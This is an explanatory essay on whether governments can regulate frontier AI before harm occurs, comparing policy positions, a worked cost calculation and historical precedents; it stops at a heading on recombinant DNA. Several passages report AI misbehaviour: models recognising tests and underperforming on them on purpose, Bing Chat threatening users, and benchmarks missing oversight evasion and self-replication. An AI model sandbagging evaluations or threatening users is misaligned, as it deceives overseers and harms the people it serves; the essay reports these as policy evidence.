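# Can governments act on the risks of advanced AI before harm occurs?

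## What does acting before harm require of a government?

The literature review *Advanced AI governance* defines AI governance roughly as the norms, laws, policies and institutions that affect how people develop and use artificial intelligence. The field covers systems already in use, such as software that scores defendants before sentencing or screens job applicants. It also covers the most capable general-purpose models, which a small number of companies build, mostly in the United States and China, and serious harms that have not happened yet. Governments met to discuss those harms at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and the meeting led to a series of scientific assessments. Over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, guided the latest one, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

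### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write text, program, answer scientific questions and much else. This definition is hard to put into a statute because models keep improving. Legislators have tried to use measures such as the money or computing power that goes into training. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which was among the best models of its day, and the final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on how governments should prepare for advanced AI, concludes that a regulatory agency should hold the definition and update it, because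 amending a statute takes many months and may fail. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, still relies partly on a fixed threshold of 10^26 computing operations to define "high-performance AI".

Transformative AI is AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. It does not exist yet, and people disagree about whether and when it will. Some of them want governments to prepare for more than the models now on sale because it might be developed.

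Preemptive action is a measure that a government takes to prevent a harm before it occurs. American writers use the similar word "preemption" for a federal law or order that displaces state law, but "federal override" is a less confusing name for that. In 2025 Congress considered an override that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The override would have reduced preemptive action in the country, because states were passing laws on frontier models and Congress was not.

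### Why some risks may not allow a second try

Governments can handle many AI harms after the fact. If a hiring tool discriminates, a court can award compensation and the employer can switch the tool off. The case for acting before harm rests on risks for which these remedies may fail.

Some harm may be irreversible. A model's weights are the numbers that hold what it learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. A company that finds a dangerous capability while its weights are secure can delay the release. But Winter and Bullock point out that if a foreign power has already stolen the weights, delaying the release no longer denies it the capability.

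Harm may also spread faster than anyone can contain it. Applications in health care, finance and education rely on the same few models, so a single flaw can appear in hospitals and banks on the same day. Bengio and colleagues add that repairing a model at that stage disrupts every service that depends on it.

The danger may begin inside a company before it releases a model. Leading developers have internal systems stronger than any they offer the public. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, found thousands of unknown security flaws in software, many of them critical. Winter and Bullock judge that a developer who released a similar model to everyone without warning would probably have broken no law, though it might have done considerable damage.

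A government that acts too soon may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting leaves people exposed to harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Winter and Bullock take the risks seriously but oppose strict regulation for now. They want governments to build the ability to act at once, and at almost any price.

### The five parts of governance capacity

Governance capacity is the information, expertise, legal authority, speed and political will that a government needs to act on a risk before harm occurs. Three public bodies have a good deal of this capacity for frontier models.

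- CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, opened as the US AI Safety Institute and in 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).
- UK AISI, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, tests frontier models for the British government.
- The EU AI Office shares the enforcement of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, with the rest of the European Commission and with national authorities.

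An imagined case shows why a government needs all five parts. A company finishes a model in March and plans to release it in May. Its testers find that the model can attack the control systems of a water utility with very little human help. A fix would take until autumn.

Developers know what data they used, which safety problems came up and how their models did in internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. If no rule requires them to report a danger they find, the ministry responsible for AI may not learn of it until it causes harm, such as the failure of a utility. Reporting need not be a large burden. The Biden administration proposed a rule that Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to send the Commerce Department one email every few months. The proposal lapsed after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

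To act before harm occurs, a government needs staff who can judge what AI companies report. If a company reports that its model succeeded in six out of ten simulated attacks, officials need to know whether that is alarming or the simulation was too easy. Under Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital, banks disclosed their internal risk models as required, but supervisors lacked the technical skill to tell whether the models worked. The consequences became visible only in the financial crisis of 2008, according to *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026). For AI, the usual obstacle is hiring. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief for the conservative America First Policy Institute, blames pay caps, slow recruitment and rules that make new officials sell their investments. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, quotes a warning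 of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise".

To act before harm occurs, a government needs legal authority as well as technical expertise. Without that authority, a company can refuse a ministry's request to wait, even if the ministry's engineers have concluded that the danger is real. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), a comparison of six governance regimes, notes that as of early 2026 UK AISI could not compel a developer to disclose anything, change a model or hold back a release. Ministers had set it up without legislation. In the United States, a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

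A government must also be able to use its authority quickly. If the ministry can block a model only after a year of consultation, the May release will go ahead. Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month while major legislation usually takes years, a mismatch that scholars call the pacing problem. Recruiting specialists, arranging secure testing and drafting flexible powers also take years, so a government that starts only when the danger is clear will probably be too late to respond quickly.

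The last requirement is political will. A minister may have the evidence, staff, power and time to stop a release and still let it proceed. Stopping it would mean facing a real complaint from the company to prevent a hypothetical attack on the utility. A rival country may also be about to release something similar, and governments that see AI as a strategic asset are reluctant to slow their own developers if they expect that other countries won't slow theirs.

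Over several years, the parts strengthen one another. A minister who is determined to act can pay for engineers, and an alarming test result can create that determination. In the weeks before a release, however, one part cannot make up for the lack of another. Twice as many engineers would not have helped the ministry that had no power to delay the release.

### The tools, from mildest to most forceful

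A government with this capacity can choose among several instruments:

1. Disclosure: the law makes developers publish their safety plans or test results, so that researchers, journalists and competitors can examine them.
2. Incident reporting: developers must tell an agency when a model has caused harm or come close to it.
3. Outside audit: an independent examiner checks whether a developer's safety plan is adequate and whether its staff follow it.
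4. Pre-release testing: government or independent specialists examine a model for dangerous capabilities before users can get at it.
5. Licensing: a developer may not build or release certain models until a regulator has approved them.
6. Limits on chips or computing power: the state restricts who may buy advanced chips, or how much computing a developer may use, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of both.
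7. Emergency orders to halt: an official with special powers tells a company to stop training or withdraw a model immediately, and any argument about it comes afterwards.

The list ranks tools by how far each, in its usual form, restricts a developer, not by whether it is legally binding. A company could refuse UK AISI's pre-release testing, which is fourth on the list, but would break the law by ignoring a statutory duty to report incidents. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from Asia. Singapore publishes detailed guidance on AI, including AI agents, but attaches no penalties to it. Japan's AI statute, fully in force since September 2025, allows the government to request information, issue guidance and name those who do not comply, but not to fine private companies.

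Most of the significant AI safety laws so far impose mild requirements. Winter and Bullock class California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as mainly disclosure laws, and the code of practice that puts the EU's AI Act into effect for general-purpose models as mainly a set of reporting duties. They propose adding audits next. Regulators in other industries have much stronger powers. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews AI-based medical devices before they go on sale, had authorised more than 1,250 of them by early 2025, and can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. Rost rates that regime "strong" on the power to correct or stop a system. The AI Act also allows authorities to take non-compliant systems off the market, though most member states did not yet have the bodies to enforce this.

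Giving a government more power is not always better. An emergency power to order a halt would be most useful in a sudden, severe danger, but a government could also use it against a company it dislikes. According to Winter and Bullock, the US Department of War has already used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for lawful positions it took in a contract negotiation. For that reason, they leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals and prefer measures such as skill in testing AI and whistleblower protection, which would help a government protect its citizens without making it much more dangerous to them.

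### Why no one can say how much is enough

There is no accepted measure of whether a country's AI governance is adequate. Several large indices rank countries, but they measure other things. Prabhakar and colleagues review three of them. The Government AI Readiness Index scores 195 governments on their ability to use AI for public benefit, which includes the strength of the local technology sector. The AGILE Index scores 40 countries on 43 indicators. The Global Index on Responsible AI, with 68,138 data points on 135 countries and jurisdictions, comes closer to measuring adequacy because it includes some evidence that governments carry out their policies. The OECD also has an index, which *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) describes as treating readiness as a composite of many capacities. A composite is useful for general comparison but poorly suited to the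 water utility case, because a high score for research can hide the absence of any power to delay a release.

Prabhakar and colleagues offer a stricter method, which ties each score to a particular provision in an official document. They acknowledge that it measures what a policy provides on paper, not enforcement or results. Policy and practice can differ widely. By early 2025, some months before the deadline, only three of the EU's 27 member states had named both of the national authorities that the AI Act requires. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) reports that, in the United States, a review of public records could verify the implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements. Agencies may have done more than the records show, but outsiders have little other evidence for judging whether government action is adequate.

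One could instead ask whether companies behave differently because of a rule, or whether harm has fallen. These questions are more relevant, but neither has a good answer yet. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the new laws were too recent to assess in detail, and that it is hard to tell how well current safety practices work without systematic incident reporting. Success is even harder to measure for the gravest risks, because it means that something did not happen. Ten years without such harm could be due to good governance, luck, or a danger that was never as large as people feared.

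The tests for measuring the danger are also incomplete. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 questions from AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. None of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, the abilities that matter most for keeping models under human control. Some testing happens outside these benchmarks; UK AISI, for example, has published results on self-replication. But the benchmarks in the analysis give regulators no common standard for checking developers' claims about these abilities.

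The remaining option is expert judgement, which Rost uses to compare six regimes. Rost asks the same six questions of each, including whether an outside body can halt a system and whether affected people can contest decisions, and grades the answers from "strong" to "failing". The voluntary safety commitments of frontier developers fail on four of the six questions. However, one analyst assigned the grades, and Rost says that another could reasonably differ on the borderline cases. With only six regimes, Rost also cannot tell whether oversight of frontier models is weak because the models are so capable or because the institutions are new and mostly voluntary.

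Better data would not settle every disagreement about AI governance, because people want different things from it. Rost marks UK AISI down on legitimacy partly because ministers narrowed its remit to security and left out bias and discrimination. An official whose main worry is an attack on the water supply might count the same decision as a strength.

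## How should a government decide while the evidence is incomplete?

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains why governments struggle to control new technologies, a problem now known as Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is young, a government can change it easily, but nobody can foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies have built businesses on the technology and the public depends on it, so change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming".

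Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was for governments to step in early and adapt their rules to new evidence, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper that applies the dilemma to AI. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes another way out, which is to predict the futures a technology might bring and ask which rules people living in them would accept.

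Prediction has a poor record, though, with errors in both directions. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. The International Energy Agency underestimated solar power for more than a decade, forecasting that growth would level off or fall while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year. Winter and Bullock, who use both examples, expect AI to be unusually hard to regulate, even compared with these cases, because a new model may have abilities that its developers don't know about at first.

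### Why evidence about AI comes late

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", a choice between acting on thin evidence and leaving people exposed. It is closely related to Collingridge's dilemma, but Collingridge was mainly concerned with how technologies become harder to change over time. The evidence dilemma is more about speed. AI models improve quickly while researchers need time to study their effects, so a careful finding may describe a model that its developer has already replaced.

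Some of the delay comes from the models. They now distinguish tests from real use more often, and in experiments some have done worse on tests than they could have. Ordinary tests also miss problems that appear only in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, language models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Outside scientists can't easily check a developer's work by repeating it, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

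The evidence is also uneven. Governments have solid evidence about AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities, but they rely on laboratory experiments, modelling and theory for dangers that depend on future abilities. The dilemma is therefore worst for these dangers, which include some of the gravest risks.

Companies have already acted without proof of danger. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they leave open whether governments should also act without proof. Others have given four main answers: regulate now, build capacity now and regulate later, rely on resilience and existing law, or leave innovation free until someone shows harm.

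### Regulate now

The simplest argument for acting now is the size of the possible loss. Some scholars reason that if AI could end human life, even a small chance of that outweighs a large chance of any ordinary benefit. Under the strictest form of the precautionary principle, developers must show that a technology is safe before they may proceed. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (Thierer and Thielman, 2026) counts the bill's measures among the most radical in the history of American legislation.

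Winter and Bullock accept the argument from catastrophe in theory but doubt that it supports a ban. Authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research, so a ban in democracies might not make a catastrophe less likely. Advanced AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. And a principle that forbids any risky step leaves out the harm that the prohibition may do. The EU uses a milder version of the principle, which requires weighing the drawbacks of regulating against those of failing to regulate.

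*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes a more modest case for early regulation, which does not depend on the risk of extinction. It responds to politicians, investors and academics who want governments to wait for better evidence. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, for example, he said that the state's approach must be based on empirical evidence and science. The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to keep existing rules until they understood how much risk AI adds beyond that of other computer systems. Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but they argue that the evidence governments have is not a fair sample of the dangers.

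The evidence is incomplete partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published what had caused it, so other developers could not learn from it. A disaster may also have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped lead engineers to discount the warnings. Industry money is also widespread in the field. In one study, a large majority of the academic computer scientists had at some point worked for a big technology company or taken its funding.

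Casper and colleagues go further and argue that calls for more evidence are a familiar way to delay regulation. They ask the reader to guess the sources of three unattributed quotations, which are hard to tell apart. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 in 2024. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Newsom commissioned after the veto, also draws lessons from tobacco.

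The comparison shows that an industry can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that people who demand evidence about AI are wrong, since a sincere sceptic would use much the same words. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as a single group.

Casper and colleagues are most useful where they distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what a developer may do with an AI system, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how the developer goes about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. They concede that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because many of these produce evidence. Suppose that a law uses computing power to decide which models it covers, and it covers the wrong one. The developer would have some unnecessary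 paperwork if the law only required registration, but would lose a product if the law banned release.

Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine fully in place, while the United States and Britain each had one, a government AI institute. The list relies heavily on written records because lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since a court may later order them to hand the documents over. Without a legal duty to document risks, an engineer who finds a flaw has a reason to keep quiet about it, and the evidence a government is waiting for may never be written down.

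Developers may object that officials will use disclosed documents to justify heavier rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if policymakers found the documents persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy should work. That seems right, but it assumes that officials can interpret what they receive. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments submitted to US agencies, cites earlier work on "information capture", in which companies gain control over a decision through the volume and technical complexity of the material they supply. Outside assessments, whistleblowers and expert staff would help officials guard against this.

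### Build capacity now, regulate later

Winter and Bullock call their strategy "radical optionality" and base it on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will bring, or how best to deal with them.
3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
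4. The institutions for that oversight take years to build.

If all four are true, a government will probably get detailed rules wrong if it writes them today, but if it waits for certainty, it will have nobody able to write good ones. Winter and Bullock therefore want it to avoid burdensome rules for now and spend heavily on information, staff and flexible legal powers. They argue that if the transition could be as large as the industrial revolution, a programme with a 95% chance of being useless would still be worth the money. They do worry about slowing innovation, so they choose measures that place little burden on developers.

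Winter and Bullock's proposal is close to that of Casper and colleagues. Both groups favour reporting duties, outside checks and whistleblower protection, and both would have governments wait before imposing substantive rules. They differ mainly in emphasis. Casper and colleagues present disclosure rules as regulation that governments should pass now, while Winter and Bullock present them as preparation for regulation that may never be necessary.

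The weakness of the strategy is that a government may not use the capacity it builds. It could hire the engineers, collect the reports and draft the plans, and still fail to recognise when to act. In Winter and Bullock's own example, the International Energy Agency had expertise but misread solar power for more than ten years. Even ministers who see the danger may lack the will to act.

Winter and Bullock offer a partial answer, which is that legislators can pass conditional rules in advance that take effect only when a stated trigger occurs. The decision is already law when the danger appears, so officials don't have to find the courage to make it. But the trigger must be something a government can measure, and a legislature must agree on it while the danger is still uncertain. Winter and Bullock also expect that strong regulation may become politically inevitable if transformative AI is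 close and the public can see serious risks, but this would not help against a harm that comes without visible warning.

They also argue that someone who wants a ban can support capacity building now and keep campaigning for the ban. A treaty against frontier development or a moratorium on data centres has no realistic chance of becoming law soon in America or Europe, whereas reporting and transparency rules have already passed in some places.

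### Rely on resilience and existing law

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. They expect its economic effects to come slowly, because companies must build products around it and reorganise their work. They also expect organisations to want evidence that a system is reliable before trusting it with important decisions, so a robot that stole paperclips because its owner asked for them "as quickly as possible" would be withdrawn long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

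Narayanan and Kapoor treat catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a catastrophe by pursuing goals its makers did not intend, as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers put its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 at about 2%, but it was either going to hit or going to miss, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should respond to such a risk by funding research and monitoring, and should be slow to restrict people. They also cite the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

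Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience for protection, meaning a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. A government can build resilience before harm occurs without knowing exactly what the harm will be. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders for dangerous sequences, which works whether the customer learned the method from a chatbot or a textbook. Hospitals and power companies can use AI to find flaws in their own software. Their list also includes early warning systems, technical experts in government, duties to report incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

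They oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The necessary knowledge is already widespread, training costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore a licence. If the policy succeeds, a few companies control powerful AI and many services depend on the same models, so one stolen model or one flaw does more damage.

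Others reach a similar position from law and economics. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of legal scholar Matthijs Maas's book on global AI governance, notes that AI mostly changes activities that already fall within traditional jurisdictions, whereas space travel opened new territory. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Howell (2026) thinks managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models. On this view, a hospital regulator should deal with medical AI because a model developer cannot foresee every use of its product.

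Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, object to relying on existing law. They see a problem in technology policy similar to what programmers call "technical debt", quick fixes that make every later change to a program harder. Congress never passed suitable laws for data brokers, cloud computing, search engines or app stores, and AI now depends on all four. Each time officials stretch a law written for another industry, the next problem becomes harder to solve. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to reorganise the existing rules and create an expert agency.

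This objection applies less to Narayanan and Kapoor than to people who want no new law at all, because both favour transparency requirements. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that their essay argues only against safety laws they see as overly aggressive, such as SB 1047. Their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

The journalist Derek Thompson made a more serious objection in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He accepted that AI's effect on jobs had so far been normal, but did not accept that its dangers were normal too. AI systems can gain abilities that their developers did not expect, including some useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Thompson thought this could justify extraordinary rules, including bans on companies selling products that are too dangerous. Attackers can also use a new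 technology without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens those who did not cause the harm, and bypasses the normal democratic process. They agree that the slow process of adoption doesn't delay attackers. They also concede that AI may give attackers a temporary advantage, as the first computer worms did, and that restricting access to advanced models may help in the short run. But they estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If restrictions can gain only a few months, governments should use that time to strengthen their defences.

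The reply works better for misuse by outsiders than for dangers inside an AI company. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on gradual tests of reliability, which an internal model that no customer has seen has not passed. They also admit that the US government is bad at what resilience requires, including passing laws, funding defences and coordinating many agencies. They propose improving ordinary policymaking, however hard that is. Their policy therefore depends on governance capacity at least as much as Winter and Bullock's does.

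In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain why a middle ground is hard to find between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superintelligent. For example, wide access to open models would strengthen defences if AI is a normal technology, but it would make a superintelligence harder to contain. They recommend cautious support for such measures and readiness to change course.

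### Leave innovation free until harm is shown

Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is the best-known American advocate of "permissionless innovation". The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises the idea as leaving people free to experiment with a technology unless it poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws to deal with specific abuses. Under this approach, the government must show harm before it restricts a developer.

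Advocates of light regulation favour the internet as a precedent, because Washington mostly left it alone and an enormous industry grew. They cite nuclear power as a warning against heavy regulation. Winter and Bullock, who disagree with Thierer about AI, accept that regulation stopped nuclear plants from competing on cost, and that air pollution from other fuels has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people as a result. In testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Thierer also blamed over-regulation for the weakness of Europe's digital industry. The European evidence is less clear, because Europe also differs from America in its capital markets and the size of its national markets.

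The position does not rule out legislation. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer (2025) urged Congress to act promptly on a national framework. The R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review* lists what he wanted the framework to contain, including a federal override of state rules on frontier developers and their models, and a standing group to settle other conflicts between federal and state policy. CAISI and its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would lead the group. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes that the threat of a presidential veto will push Congress towards light rules that still address the main concerns.

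Winter and Bullock answer Thierer with a comparison to nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy them, however badly governments have regulated nuclear power. If AI becomes comparably important to the military, governments will regulate it, and an unprepared government is likely to regulate harshly and badly. People who care about innovation therefore have their own reason to want competent regulators in place beforehand.

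A defender of Thierer's approach can reply that this argument assumes what it needs to prove. Unlike nuclear weapons, transformative AI does not exist, and Winter and Bullock agree that it would have been foolish to write detailed rules for nuclear weapons before anyone was developing them. Thierer's test would permit the government to act if a model posed a concrete, near-term threat.

But a government that requires no reports may not notice the threat. The federal override would make noticing it harder if Congress did not replace the state rules it displaced, which include the disclosure laws of California and New York. Thierer's standard may be reasonable for deciding when to restrict a company, but it doesn't give a government a way to find out whether a company has met it.

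### A worked example

A simple calculation helps show where the four positions disagree. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate the risk from AI. Suppose a new technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous and, if it is, will cause a loss of 100. A rule costs 4 and removes 80% of the loss, leaving 20.

If the government acts now, it loses 4 for certain and still has a 0.1 chance of losing another 20, so its expected loss is 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.

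If the government waits, it pays nothing unless the technology is dangerous. If the technology is dangerous, there is a chance q that a warning comes in time and the government acts on it. In that case, it pays 4 for the rule and loses 20, a total of 24. Otherwise it loses the full 100. Since the chance of danger is 0.1, the expected cost of waiting is 0.1 × (24q + 100(1 − q)), or 10 − 7.6q. This is lower than the expected cost of acting now only if q is above about 0.53.

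The government can also wait but spend 0.5 on capacity, such as testing staff and reporting systems, to raise q. Suppose q starts at 0.4.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0.1 × 100 | 10 |
| Act now | 4 + 0.1 × 20 | 6 |
| Wait, q = 0.4 | 10 − 7.6 × 0.4 | 6.96 |
| Build capacity, q rises to 0.7 | 0.5 + 10 − 7.6 × 0.7 | 5.18 |
| Build capacity, q rises only to 0.55 | 0.5 + 10 − 7.6 × 0.55 | 6.32 |

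Building capacity is the best choice if it raises q to 0.7, but acting now is better if q rises only to 0.55. The break-even point is about 0.59. A government should therefore ask how much earlier the new staff would detect a danger, and whether ministers would listen to them.

Supporters of each position dispute a different part of the calculation. Those who want a strict ban think the loss is much larger than 100. With a loss of 1,000 and everything else unchanged, waiting is better only if q is above about 0.95, so even good capacity is a poor substitute for acting now.

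Winter and Bullock also think that the stakes are enormous. They argue for waiting mainly because they doubt that a government can write an effective rule for a technology it does not yet understand. If an early rule removes only 30% of the loss instead of 80%, acting now costs 4 + 0.1 × 70 = 11, which is worse than never acting. A rule that officials write later, with better information, might still remove 80%.

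Casper and colleagues would argue that a government can influence q, because without disclosure rules companies have reasons not to record the warnings that q depends on. In this example, the process rules Casper and colleagues propose belong with the spending on capacity, even though they are regulation.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the probability of 0.1. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards. AI catastrophe has no comparable record of past events and no precise model, so forecasters' estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor would also add spending on resilience, which the table omits. If spending 1 on resilience halves the loss, waiting with q at 0.4 costs 4.56 in total, less than any entry in the table. The halving is as much a guess as the 0.1, but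 many resilience measures would help whether or not AI caused the harm.

Thierer's position makes sense if the danger is less likely or the rule more expensive. If the chance of danger is 0.05, acting now costs 5 and waiting costs 5 − 3.8q, so waiting is better if there is any chance of a useful warning. The same is true if the chance of danger stays at 0.1 and the rule costs 8.

The example assumes that a late rule costs no more than an early one, but Collingridge expected change to become expensive once people depend on a technology. That would weaken the case for waiting. If the late rule costs 20, waiting is better than acting now only if q is above about 0.67.

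If the government imposes an unnecessary rule on a harmless technology one time in four, these false alarms add 0.9 to the cost of waiting. The cost of the successful capacity policy then rises from 5.18 to 6.08, slightly more than the cost of acting now.

### What the example leaves out

The calculation treats the cost of a rule as fixed, but a rule can also reduce competition. A large developer can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a start-up, so a rule may protect the companies it was meant to restrain. Winter and Bullock think SB 1047's drafters probably added its $100 million threshold to reassure small firms about this. If the loss of competition raises the cost of the rule from 4 to 6, acting now costs 8, and waiting becomes better once q is above about 0.27. The loss of competition may also affect safety. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if only a few companies can build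 leading models, only those companies' researchers will have enough access to study them closely.

The example also leaves out whether a government can undo its rule. Suppose that half the cost of 4 falls in later years, and that by then research shows whether the technology is dangerous. If the technology is harmless, the government can repeal the rule, and the cost will be only 2. This lowers the expected cost of acting now from 6 to 4.2 and makes early action look much better. Expiry dates and regular reviews could provide some of this benefit.

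Repeal is often difficult. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory systems tend to be "stickier" than people expect, since later decisions build on earlier ones. But it is possible. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that court rulings and executive decisions eventually reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Some harms are harder to reverse than those restrictions were. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and the example gives that loss the same weight as one a government could repair.

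Finally, the example leaves out the technology's benefits. If an early rule delays benefits worth 5, acting now costs 11, again more than never acting. Nobody knows the right figure for AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor think there is no reliable way to calculate it. The delayed benefits may include protection from other dangers. For example, a rule that delays a model for a year might also delay a vaccine that researchers would have designed with it.

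## Have governments acted early on other dangerous technologies?

Governments have acted on several dangerous technologies before a disaster, although in some cases scientists or campaigners acted first, and in others governments dealt with only part of the problem early. The history of drug regulation, however, mostly supports the common assumption that governments act only after a disaster.

### Drugs and the atomic bomb

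In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. No federal law required the company to test the product first. Officials could prosecute only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. A stronger drug bill had been stuck in Congress since 1933. Congress passed a version of it in 1938, which required manufacturers to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

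A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957 without any government review of its safety. Pregnant women took it, and around 10,000 children in dozens of countries were born with severe malformations. The company withdrew it in late 1961. In the United States, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey received an application to sell thalidomide under the 1938 law in September 1960 and kept sending it back because the safety data were poor. At first she did not know about the birth defects and was more worried about reports of nerve damage. At least 17 children in the United States were affected, mainly because the manufacturer had already given doctors samples for loosely controlled trials.

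In October 1962 Congress closed that gap and also made companies prove that their drugs worked. Britain had no system for reviewing drug safety before thalidomide. It set up a review committee in 1963 and passed a full licensing law in 1968.

Governments therefore acted after harm both times. But the law that followed the first disaster spared Americans most of the second, even though nobody at the FDA had foreseen the particular danger. It worked because the company had to show that the drug was safe and couldn't. This is good evidence for creating legal powers in advance, but the history also suggests that legislatures may not grant them until after a disaster.

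A disaster does not guarantee action either. By 1946 people knew what an atomic bomb did to a city. That June, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic activity, starting with the uranium mines. Its inspectors would have free access, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

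Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, with countries banning and destroying the bombs before negotiating inspections. The Soviet government was secretly building its own bomb, and Baruch's plan would have made it stop while the Americans kept theirs. The Soviet plan would have made the Americans disarm without a way to check on anyone else. The UN's atomic commission endorsed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and one other country abstaining. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. A worldwide treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect only in 1970, when five countries already had them.

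### Recombinant DNA

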